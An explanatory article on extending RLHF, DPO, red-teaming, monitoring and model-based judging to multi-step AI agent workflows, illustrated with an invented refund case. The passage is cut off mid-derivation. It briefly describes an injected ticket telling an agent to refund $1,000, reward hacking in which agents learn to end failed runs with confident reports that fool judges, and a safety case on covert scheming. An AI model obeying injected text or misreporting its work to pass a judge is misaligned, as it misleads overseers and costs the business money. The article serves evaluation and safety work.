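# Applying RLHF, red-teaming and continuous monitoring to whole AI workflows

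## The three practices for a single model, and what a workflow adds

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), red-teaming and continuous monitoring to try to make large language models behave acceptably. A large language model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and continues it one fragment at a time. Its output depends on billions of numerical parameters, which the developer sets by training. RLHF adjusts those parameters so that the answers suit human judges. Red-teaming means trying to make the model misbehave, usually before release. Monitoring means inspecting what the model does once people are using it.

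All three practices were developed around a model that receives a prompt and returns an answer. Many models now work inside larger workflows, where they query databases, edit files or send payments over many steps while employees check some of the results. Developers are extending the three practices to these workflows, but this is awkward in places because much of a workflow consists of ordinary software and people, with no parameters to train.

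### Training on comparisons

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to a wide range of instructions to build InstructGPT from its earlier model, GPT-3. The paper illustrates the parts of RLHF well.

The team hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, so ranking produces many comparisons for little work. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, the language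 model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers in the contractors' place, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifted the language model towards answers with high scores.

To get from comparisons to numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how preferences arise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual one, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers the first of two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards:

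$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its rewards make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The language model then has to maximise this objective:

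$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model under training, $r_\phi$ is the reward model, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The first term is the expected reward. The second term penalizes the language model for moving away from the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far its distribution over answers has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the language model moves too far from the reference model.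 Without the penalty, the language model may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The human preferences used in RLHF are a noisy signal. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgments they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. Training on these preferences still worked well enough that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

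A reward model is also a liability. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that a badly trained one can greatly affect everything learned from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does without one. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

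The best possible model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards reward. The formula also shows how much work $\beta$ does. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores one point above another improves its odds against it by a factor of about 2.7; at $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. The quantity $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and since it is a sum over every possible answer, computing it is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the model:

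$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it drops out. What remains is a loss for each comparison, and training minimises its average over all of them. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other, and $h(y)$ for the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed from the reference model:

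$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the other, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

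In both methods, contractors judge a model's answers to a prompt, and only the language model's parameters change. In RLHF, a reward model then scores answers on the contractors' behalf. Ouyang and colleagues call their training setup a bandit environment, after the slot machine, because the model sees one prompt, gives one response and receives one reward. The episode ends there, so nothing in it depends on what the response would have caused.

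### Attacking a model, and watching it

In a red-teaming exercise, testers, who may be employees, outside specialists or other models, write prompts meant to draw out answers the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. The testers or a classifier then decide whether each answer breaks the developer's rules. The developer changes the model in response, typically by training it further on examples in which it refuses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that developers have every incentive to do this kind of red-teaming well, since they can fix what they find and avoid bad press. A clean result is still limited evidence of safety, because a prompt that nobody tried may draw out a worse answer than any the testers obtained.

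Monitoring begins when the model has users. A company that hosts its own model can store prompts and answers and search them for abuse, using classifiers to flag suspicious accounts and analysts to review them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building the same judgement into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account, while the model has to judge each query separately, and an attack that has already happened is evidence of what the user wanted. The response is mostly to cut off access by suspending the account, though prosecutors may also take an interest. The model's parameters don't change until at least the next round of training. When Narayanan and Kapoor were writing, developers disclosed so little that it was hard to tell how well monitoring worked. The exception they could cite was a post on how Microsoft and OpenAI had disrupted hacking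 groups that used language models.

### A refund, step by step

A workflow is everything that produces an outcome: the model, the software around it, its tools and data, and the people who direct and review it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses the word more narrowly, for the sequence of steps that meets a user's goal. The wider sense includes the things those steps depend on, where many of the problems arise.

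The harness is the software around the model. It builds the model's prompts, keeps its memory and executes its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request by the model for an action, such as reading a file or issuing a payment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A run (papers often write "trajectory" or "rollout") is one attempt at a task from start to finish. A step is one model output within the run, with the tool result that follows it.

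Both companies use customer refunds as an illustration. Suppose a customer writes that a coffee machine arrived cracked and asks for the $240 back. The harness puts this ticket in a prompt with the shop's standing instructions. First, the model requests the order record, which the harness fetches from the database. Second, it retrieves the refund policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days. Third, it calls the payment tool with the amount. The harness pays anything up to $100 at once, a limit borrowed from Anthropic's sample test for a support agent, and holds larger sums for a clerk to approve or decline. An approval gate is a point like this, where the workflow stops until a person allows an action. Fourth, the model writes to the customer.

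OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change anything, whether someone can undo the change, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. By that scheme, the order lookup is low risk and the payment tool is high risk. But a lot can go wrong before the payment, and some things can go wrong after it.

| Place in the workflow | What can go wrong there | What would repair it |
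|---|---|---|
| The ticket | Its text contains an instruction aimed at the model | Screening of tickets; tighter limits on the payment tool |
| The prompt that the harness builds | The harness cuts a long ticket short and loses the sentence that matters | A change to the harness code |
| The order lookup | The database returns another customer's order | A corrected query |
| The policy retrieval | The search returns last year's policy | Deleting the old document |
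| The payment tool | The payment goes through, the confirmation times out, the harness tries again and the customer receives $480 | A rule against paying twice on one order |
| The clerk | Forty requests arrive in an hour and the clerk approves them unread | Fewer requests, or more clerks |

None of these faults originates in the model's parameters, and in several the model itself appears to do nothing wrong, as when it receives last year's policy and applies it exactly. The ticket is a mixed case because prompt injection comes from outside the model, but training can make a model more or less likely to obey it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* defines prompt injection as untrusted text that enters an AI system and is intended to override its instructions. The company's practical guide gives the example of a user message that tells the agent to forget its instructions and refund $1,000.

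If one of InstructGPT's contractors saw only the final message from this run, they would prefer a courteous confirmation whether the customer had received $240, $480 or nothing. Training on that judgement would not fix the double payment, because the contractor never saw it. Researchers can train several components from one judgement of the outcome, but a payment tool has no parameters to adjust.

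Even someone who sees the whole run can blame or credit the wrong part. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* retells a case from an Anthropic engineer who was comparing two models on a database task. The newer model scored better. It tended to add LIMIT clauses to its queries, which cap the number of rows a database returns, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the improvement vanished once the engineer repaired the harness. The models' results had differed, but mostly because of the defect rather than the models' general ability. This is a single anecdote in a software vendor's write-up, but the mechanism is plausible.

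A developer who works only on the model is working on one of seven places where a fault can occur. As an invented example, suppose the model and each of the six places in the table work correctly in 98% of runs, independently of one another. About 13% of runs would then contain at least one fault. A perfect model would reduce that to about 11%. Real faults are neither independent nor equally frequent, and a better model might notice some of the others, such as an order in the wrong customer's name.

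### Where safety lies

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that safety depends on the setting in which a model is deployed and that, with a few exceptions, one cannot ask or answer a safety question about the model alone.

Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, mentioning an urgent deadline and asking the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is behind the link, where the model writing the email never sees it. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. They think biology has the same problem, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. The defences therefore have to be mainly at the point of attack, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

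The argument also changes the purpose of red-teaming. Any model can be misused, so testers should look for attacks that have newly become feasible, in time for defenders to prepare. Developers have a reason to avoid this work, because building the strongest attack they can may reveal a danger they can't remove from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead it.

OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT supports them on one point. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful, but stopped because the contractors had to speculate too much about how anyone would use the text. They switched to narrower questions, including one that specified a setting by asking whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

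The essay is about misuse. Its authors think the argument also holds, though less strongly, for many accidents, for reward hacking (scoring well on a reward without doing what it was meant to measure) and for prompt injection, but they do not develop it for these cases. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They do not call red-teaming or alignment training useless.

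Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with the essay *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepts much of the argument but rejects its blanket form. In his view, some safety measures belong in the model, and others belong in the system or in the setting where people use it. Finding the best place takes skill and careful thought about the particular risk, and a general statement that rules out one level doesn't help with that.

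Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than the titles suggest. They had originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery among the exceptions to their argument. A reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person depicted has consented, and they agreed that the example supported their argument instead. But they added that many developers refuse all requests for nudes, that this tradeoff is worthwhile, and that developers can try to enforce it in the model, whereas refusing all email requests would be hard to justify. They are weighing the harm of refusing innocent requests for one kind of risk at a time, and O'Keefe seems unlikely to object to that.

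A workflow also weakens the premise about missing context. The model in the refund example can look up the order and check the delivery date, which a chatbot asked for an email cannot do. But it still depends on what the tools return, and the stale policy is enough to make it decide wrongly. For workflows, O'Keefe's rule seems the better guide. A team following it would train the model against injected instructions, cap the payment tool as well, and fix the double payment in the harness, where it happens. The opposing essay still applies as a warning about habit, since a team that controls only the model will tend to look for every remedy there.

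The field tests models more often than whole systems. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, officials and company representatives from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting consensus document describes evaluations of model capabilities as almost ubiquitous, though very uneven in rigour. Engineers of flight controls and nuclear reactors have long assessed system safety, meaning whether a critical system keeps working when a person makes a mistake, an insider turns hostile or one component fails. Their tools include hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which a system can cause harm. For AI, according to the same document, audits of systems and of the organisations that run them are not common, though it gives no figures.

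Sometimes it is unclear whether a safety claim concerns the model or the workflow around it. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, partly because doing so would require the stealth of a highly skilled human. Six outside reviewers, who describe their work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), spent about four person-months on the safety case and doubted the premise about stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. No concealment was involved; the code had access to a privileged channel, and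 the ordinary controls failed.

The reviewers also could not tell whether "AI model" in the published safety case meant the language model alone or also its harness, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Until a developer specifies this, nobody can say whether the safety case's conclusion still holds once someone connects the model to a payment tool.

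## Judging a whole run instead of a single answer

RLHF starts from human judgement. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT had a fairly simple task, because they could read each answer in full and nothing that happened afterwards could change which was better.

The refund run is harder to judge because the transcript doesn't prove that the customer received the $240. It contains the model's request for a payment, the payment tool's reply and the model's statement that the money is on its way, and all three can be wrong. A judge has to check the payment records to find out whether the customer got the money. To decide whether the customer should have got it, the judge also needs the order, the policy in force that day and the clerk's decision.

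Comparison is also less helpful for whole runs than for single answers. If one model begins by looking up the order and another by asking the customer for a photograph, they are soon dealing with different situations. A reviewer can still ask which run was better, but a company with one finished run usually needs to know whether it was good enough.

Reading a run also takes time. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of runs that could last hundreds of steps, and the annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. The runs came from computer-use agents, models that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking, typing or running commands. Much of the research on judging runs concerns these agents.

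### Final state, process and side effects

A judge can check a run's final state (whether the customer received the right amount), its process (such as whether the model read the refund policy before paying), and its side effects (anything else the run changed). The same run can pass one check and fail another, as in these invented versions of the coffee-machine refund.

| What happens | Final state | Process | Side effects |
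|---|---|---|---|
| The model pays $240 without reading the policy, which happens to allow it | Right | Bad | None |
| The model reads the order and the policy and requests $240, the clerk approves, and the harness pays twice | Wrong | Good on the model's part | None apart from the overpayment |
| The search returns last year's policy, and the model applies it exactly and refuses a refund that is now due | Wrong | Good, given what the model saw | None |
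| The model checks everything and pays $240, but also overwrites the customer's delivery address | Right | One stray step | A wrong address |

If a developer rewards only the final state, the run that skipped the policy gets the full reward. The model may then learn to skip the policy, which does no harm until a customer asks for a refund 45 days after delivery. The run with the double payment gets a low reward, although the model had nothing to correct.

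Programs can often check the final state. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. At the end of a run, a program compares the shop's database with its expected state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but a program checks only what its author specified. A program that looks for a $240 refund on the order will find one even after the double payment, and pass the run.

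A program can also be too strict. In a data-analysis task that Pisupati and colleagues examined, the agent calculated the right averages and rounded them to two decimal places. The checker marked them wrong because the reference answers had more than ten decimal places, although the instructions did not mention rounding. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a model judge over about 1,000 runs that programs had already scored. People then reviewed the 71 runs on which the two disagreed, without knowing which verdict was the model's, and agreed with the model more often than with the program.

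Judging the process requires a definition of a good step. The Youtu-Agent team (2025), in *CUARewardBench*, defines it by its effect on the chance of success. Write $p(S \mid o_t)$ for the probability that the run will succeed, given the state $o_t$ of the computer before step $t$. The action $a_t$ is correct if

$$p(S \mid o_{t+1}, a_t) > p(S \mid o_t)$$

and incorrect if the probability falls. Nobody can calculate these probabilities, so the annotators had to estimate whether an action helped. They labelled 272 whole runs and, separately, 346 single actions that mattered a great deal to the result. Some were bad actions in successful runs, and some were good actions in failed ones.

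This definition is about usefulness, so paying at once without reading the policy could count as a good step, because it makes an eligible customer more likely to end up with $240. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and counts a run as safe only if every step meets a criterion written for that case. In one case, a user asks an agent to book a row of seats at a show for "the product leads", using the same card as last time. There are three saved cards, and nobody has told the agent who the product leads are. The criterion requires the agent to notice such gaps before it books anything, so an agent that guesses fails even if all its guesses are right.

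Researchers also disagree about whether side effects should make a run a failure. Youtu-Agent fails a run if it leaves behind an unwanted change that somebody would have to undo. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) first decides whether the run did its task, then rates the side effects of successful runs separately. If an agent is asked to read a message and deletes it after reading it, Youtu-Agent would count the run as a failure, while *OSReward* would count it as a success with the lowest rating for side effects. *OSReward* does include one part of the process in its definition of success, since it fails any run in which the agent guesses a correct answer instead of finding it. Success rates from the two benchmarks therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

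### How small errors add up

Suppose that a run has twenty steps and that each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$$

so about 82% of runs are faultless and nearly one in five contains a mistake. At 100 steps, the length of the longest runs in *OSReward*, only 37% would be faultless. To get 90% of twenty-step runs through without a mistake, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

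Real errors probably aren't independent. A model that misreads an order will probably repeat the mistake, which concentrates errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. A model can also notice and correct a mistake, so the 82% is a reason to expect bad steps in many runs that end well, not a forecast of how many will end well.

Some tasks leave less room for recovery. Wang and colleagues divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals and kept only tasks in which an agent has to complete the earlier subgoals before the later ones. A check of the final state gives an agent zero whether it fails at the first subgoal or the last, but labels on the subgoals show how far it got. The labels also show wasted steps. Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but spent more than 50 steps on actions irrelevant to any of them. It scored 75.7% on these tasks, against 83.4% on the older benchmark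 OSWorld, which judges only the final state. The new tasks are also longer and involve more applications, so the gap doesn't measure how much a final-state check overlooks.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge that works step by step. If it wrongly objects to 5% of good steps, and its errors are again independent, it will object at least once in 64% of faultless twenty-step runs. A judge can therefore look accurate on single steps but be unreliable on whole runs.

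### When people agree

Researchers measure model judges against human verdicts, so it matters how often people agree. In Chen and colleagues' study, two annotators gave the same label to 210 of 216 runs, or 97.2%. Sun and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 1,128 runs. All three agreed on only 75% of the runs, and any two agreed 83% of the time. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the 282 disputed runs, and the team discarded 109 runs with other defects, leaving 1,019. The work took about 800 hours, including a further check of the hardest cases.

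Part of the difference in agreement probably comes from what the annotators were asked. Chen and colleagues gave them a written criterion for each case, such as what the agent had to clarify before it booked the seats. Sun and colleagues asked whether the agent had fulfilled an instruction. Other annotators had already screened the instructions for ambiguity, but those judging the runs still had to decide what counted as fulfilling them. InstructGPT's contractors answered an even looser question, which answer was better, and agreed about 73% of the time. The studies also differ in their runs and annotators, and raw percentages depend on how often people would agree by chance. Two of the three models in Chen and colleagues' sample rarely behaved safely, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

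*OSWorld-Pro* offers a cleaner comparison, because the same people answered four questions about the same steps. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.987 for which subgoal a step was aimed at, 0.940 for whether the step completed the subgoal, 0.869 for whether the step made progress, and 0.847 for whether the subgoal was feasible.

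Those are all high, but Wang and colleagues give a sensible explanation for the order. If an agent adds a feature to a program and introduces a bug at the same time, people can reasonably disagree about whether that is progress. And when an agent is searching menus for an option, it may seem not to exist until somebody opens the right submenu. A narrow criterion settles such questions in advance, so judging the run is mostly a matter of reading it carefully.

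Two people judging the refund may well disagree on "Did the model handle this well?" They would rarely disagree on "Did the model retrieve the current policy before it called the payment tool?", but they could both answer yes about a run that paid the customer twice, for a total of $480. Narrow criteria are easier to agree on partly because they leave things out. If whoever wrote the criterion forgot about double payments, every judge who applies it will miss them.

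### How well models judge

Judging about a thousand runs takes people hundreds of hours, so they can't supply the verdicts that training needs, and developers use other models as judges instead. Sun and colleagues tested 27 such judges. Each received the agent's written reasoning and actions for the whole run, plus the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, matching the human verdict on 89.7% of runs, close to the 90% that the researchers describe as a common bar for training.

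They then tested the judges on 284 hard cases, mostly runs on which their own annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped to 69.7%, the same score a program would get by answering "fail" every time. It was still more useful than such a program because it recognised about 70% of both the successes and the failures. The average judge scored 52%.

The other studies test judges on individual steps as well as final outcomes. Several report an F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The studies use different measures and runs of different difficulty, so the rows can't be ranked against one another.

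| Study | What the judge decides | Result for the best model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the run succeeded | 89.7% accuracy, or 69.7% on hard cases |
| *CUARewardBench* | Whether the run succeeded | 82.0% accuracy |
| *CUARewardBench* | Whether a key action helped | 67.9% accuracy |
| Wan and colleagues | Whether the run succeeded, on hard cases | F1 of 77.9, against 82.2 for a human expert |
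| Wan and colleagues | Which steps were wrong | F1 of 45.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a step completed its subgoal | F1 of 94.3, against 97.6 for people |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a step made progress | F1 of 74.7, against 94.1 for people |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the subgoal was feasible | F1 of 61.9, against 91.6 for people |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Where a step went wrong, and why | About 88% right on the place and 65% on the reason |
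| Chen and colleagues | Whether every step met the safety criterion | 96.2% agreement with people |

The figures from Wang and colleagues are for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, their best judge overall. The 96.2% from Chen and colleagues is 202 of the 210 runs on which their two annotators agreed, so it excludes the six runs that people found hardest. The *CUARewardBench* figures come from openly downloadable models from 2025, so current judges would probably do better.

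Model judges come close to people on questions with a definite answer but fall well behind when judging the quality of individual steps. Wan and colleagues collected human labels for 5,634 steps, of which about 500 were wrong. A judge that approved every step would be right about 91% of the time but catch no wrong steps, so they report F1. Their best step judge found 43% of the wrong steps, and slightly more than half of the steps it flagged were correct. They deliberately kept runs whose screenshots left the outcome unclear, so ordinary runs may be easier to judge.

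A judge can also flag a faulty step for the wrong reason. Pisupati and colleagues had three AI judges criticise each step of customer-support and coding runs, then asked data scientists to assess the criticisms. The judges saw only what had happened before each step, as a monitor on a live run would, while the data scientists saw the whole run. Of 1,131 criticisms, the data scientists accepted 555 outright. They found that 289 pointed to a real error but explained it badly, and 287 objected to a step with nothing wrong. They reviewed only steps that a judge had flagged, so the study could not measure how many errors all three judges missed.

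Showing a judge the steps after an action doesn't necessarily make it more accurate at judging that action. The Youtu-Agent team compared a prompt that showed the run only up to the action with one that showed the whole run. With the team's best model, the whole-run prompt raised the share of bad actions caught from 44.5% to 67.7%, but lowered the share of good actions approved from 89.0% to 66.1%. Overall accuracy barely changed. The judge mostly became stricter, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

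### Shared mistakes

Sun and colleagues found that a vote among the three best judges gained only about one percentage point over the best judge alone, because the judges tended to fail on the same runs rather than at random. Across all 27 judges, wrongly accepting a failed run was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one. Accepting an unfinished task accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

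The judges relied mainly on the agent's text. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. The actions in the text are useful evidence, but the text often ends with a statement that the agent has finished, and a judge that relies on that statement will pass a failed run.

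Showing a judge more screenshots may not improve its verdicts. Wan and colleagues always included the decisive screenshot and found that verdicts got worse as they added others from the run. Meaningless images of the same length did not have this effect, so the problem seems to be that other plausible evidence competes with the decisive screenshot. Sun and colleagues saw no clear trend when they varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen, though their judges also had the complete text. Sometimes the evidence isn't on the screen. In *CUARewardBench*, an agent correctly compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file size.

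Side effects are the least tested. Sun and colleagues asked judges to distinguish successful runs with no unwanted changes from successful runs with minor unwanted changes that the agent had undone or that hardly mattered. The best judge averaged 58.7% across the two groups, compared with 50% for giving every run the same rating. Only one successful run had caused lasting harm, and the researchers removed it as a safety concern. We can therefore learn almost nothing from their results about how reliably a judge would notice the overwritten address.

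### What the reward inherits

In training, every wrong verdict gives the agent a wrong reward. Suppose an agent completes 20% of its tasks and is judged by Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 27 judges. On the full *OSReward* set, this judge accepted 91.1% of successes and 11.1% of failures. At those rates, it would accept about 182 successes and 89 failures out of 1,000 runs, so about a third of the rewarded runs would be failures.

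Some of that is noise, which matters less over many runs. The shared mistakes are worse because an agent can learn to exploit them, which is how reward hacking can begin. For example, if failed runs that end with a confident report tend to pass, training will reward confident reports and make them more common whether or not the work gets done.

One response is to train a judge on failed runs that look like successes. Sun and colleagues did this as part of training OS-Shepherd, a small judge. On their hard cases, it caught 57.6% of failures, compared with 14.1% for the model they started from. But it also accepted only 66.3% of genuine successes, down from 97.7%. The researchers estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd.

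Another option is to let judges abstain. The Youtu-Agent team combined three judges and kept a verdict only if all three agreed. Of the runs the combined judges called successful, 89.8% were, against 82.9% for the most precise single judge. By the team's figures, however, the combination gave no verdict on about a third of runs and more than half of individual actions. The team hasn't tested it in training, where the discarded runs might be the most useful to learn from.

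Wan and colleagues did train agents with their judge, SeekJudge, which first turns every step into a few lines of text. It then looks for the decisive moment in that text and examines one screenshot at a time, which avoids the crowding they had found. They trained two models on three groups of computer tasks, using either SeekJudge's scores or the benchmark's own programs as the reward. Training with the programs produced the highest success on the training tasks, as expected, since the programs also measured success. On new tasks, the agents trained with SeekJudge beat those trained with the programs by an average of 3.3 points (5.1 for one model and 1.5 for the other). Each group had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so this is modest evidence, but it suggests that an exact program isn't necessarily the better source of reward. The choice of judge still mattered, since one of the two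 models scored about five points lower when trained with two earlier model judges than with the programs.

None of these judges would catch the double refund from a transcript that records one payment. The remedy is to add another measurement point, a place in the workflow where something is recorded or scored. The obvious one here is the payment ledger. The model judge could assess the message to the customer while a program compares the ledger with the order, and the run would then correctly get a low score.

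## Dividing the credit for an outcome among the steps

Once the evidence includes the payment ledger, a judge can score the refund run fairly reliably. But the score is for the whole run, and the model writes its text one fragment, or token, at a time. Training has to turn that single score into changes in the probability of each token. A score of zero doesn't show which step was at fault, and working that out is called credit assignment.

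A developer could try to avoid the problem by applying direct preference optimisation to single steps, such as by asking annotators to choose between two policy searches. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works poorly for long runs. Somebody has to divide the task into stages in advance, and the annotators' preference doesn't show whether the chosen search later led to a correct result. The comparisons are also fixed, so the model gets no practice at recovering when a search returns useless results or a website blocks it. The paper favours reinforcement learning on complete runs.

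### From a run to an update

The harness starts several runs of the same task, ideally in a copy of the shop where no real money moves. At each step, it adds the tool's result to the text the model reads next. Each run receives a single score when it ends, called the outcome reward. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in high-scoring runs more probable and those in low-scoring runs less probable.

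Tool results are part of the run's text too, but the algorithm leaves them out of this update. To see why, write $H_k$ for everything in the run before step $k$, $a_k$ for what the model writes at that step and $o_k$ for the tool's result. The probability of the whole run is

$$P_\theta(\text{run}) = \prod_k \pi_\theta(a_k \mid H_k)\; P_{\text{env}}(o_k \mid H_k, a_k)$$

Only the first factor contains the model's parameters $\theta$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the tool's part disappears from the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

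$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{run}) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid H_k)$$

For a given request, the order database returns the same record regardless of the model's parameters. If a developer mistakenly included the record's tokens in the training loss, training would teach the model to invent order records. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of masking tool results out of the loss while leaving them in the text the model reads.

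The size of the update depends on the run's advantage, which measures how much better it did than expected. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, takes the expectation from a second network that learns to predict rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024, does without that network and compares each run with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

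Here $R_i$ is the reward of run $i$. Suppose the model attempts the coffee-machine refund four times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.

| Run | What happens | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model looks up the order, reads the policy and requests $240, which the customer receives | 1 | +1.73 |
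| 2 | The model looks up the order, reads the policy and requests $420 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | The model looks up the order, skips the policy and refuses the refund | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | The model opens another customer's order and refunds that amount | 0 | −0.58 |

In run 2 the model found the right order, but its lookup still receives an advantage of −0.58, the same as the request for $420. If run 1 had included a pointless second lookup, that lookup would have received +1.73. Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to +0.75 and −0.25, but every token in a run still gets the same advantage.

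Some of the unfairness cancels out. The correct lookup appears in runs 1, 2 and 3, where its advantages add up to about +0.58, so this group makes it more likely. The request for $420 appears only in run 2 and has an advantage of −0.58. Over thousands of groups, useful steps should become more likely because they occur more often in successful runs. But learning this way is slow. A first step that all four runs share gets a total advantage of zero, however essential it is, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every run fails.

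### When failed runs contain more tool calls

The cancelling works only if useful steps are more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Tool calls can break this pattern, because a model whose call has just failed tends to call again. Failed runs then contain many tool calls, all with negative advantages. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when the total advantage across tool calls turns negative.

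The analysis concerns a common variant of GRPO in which a run's reward counts once for every step when the algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation. Take a group with both successes (reward 1) and failures (reward 0). Let $M$ be its number of steps, $N$ its number of model-written tokens, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Let $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ be the average number of tool-call tokens per step in the successful and the failed runs. The total credit on tool-call tokens is then

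$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,\big(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\big)$$

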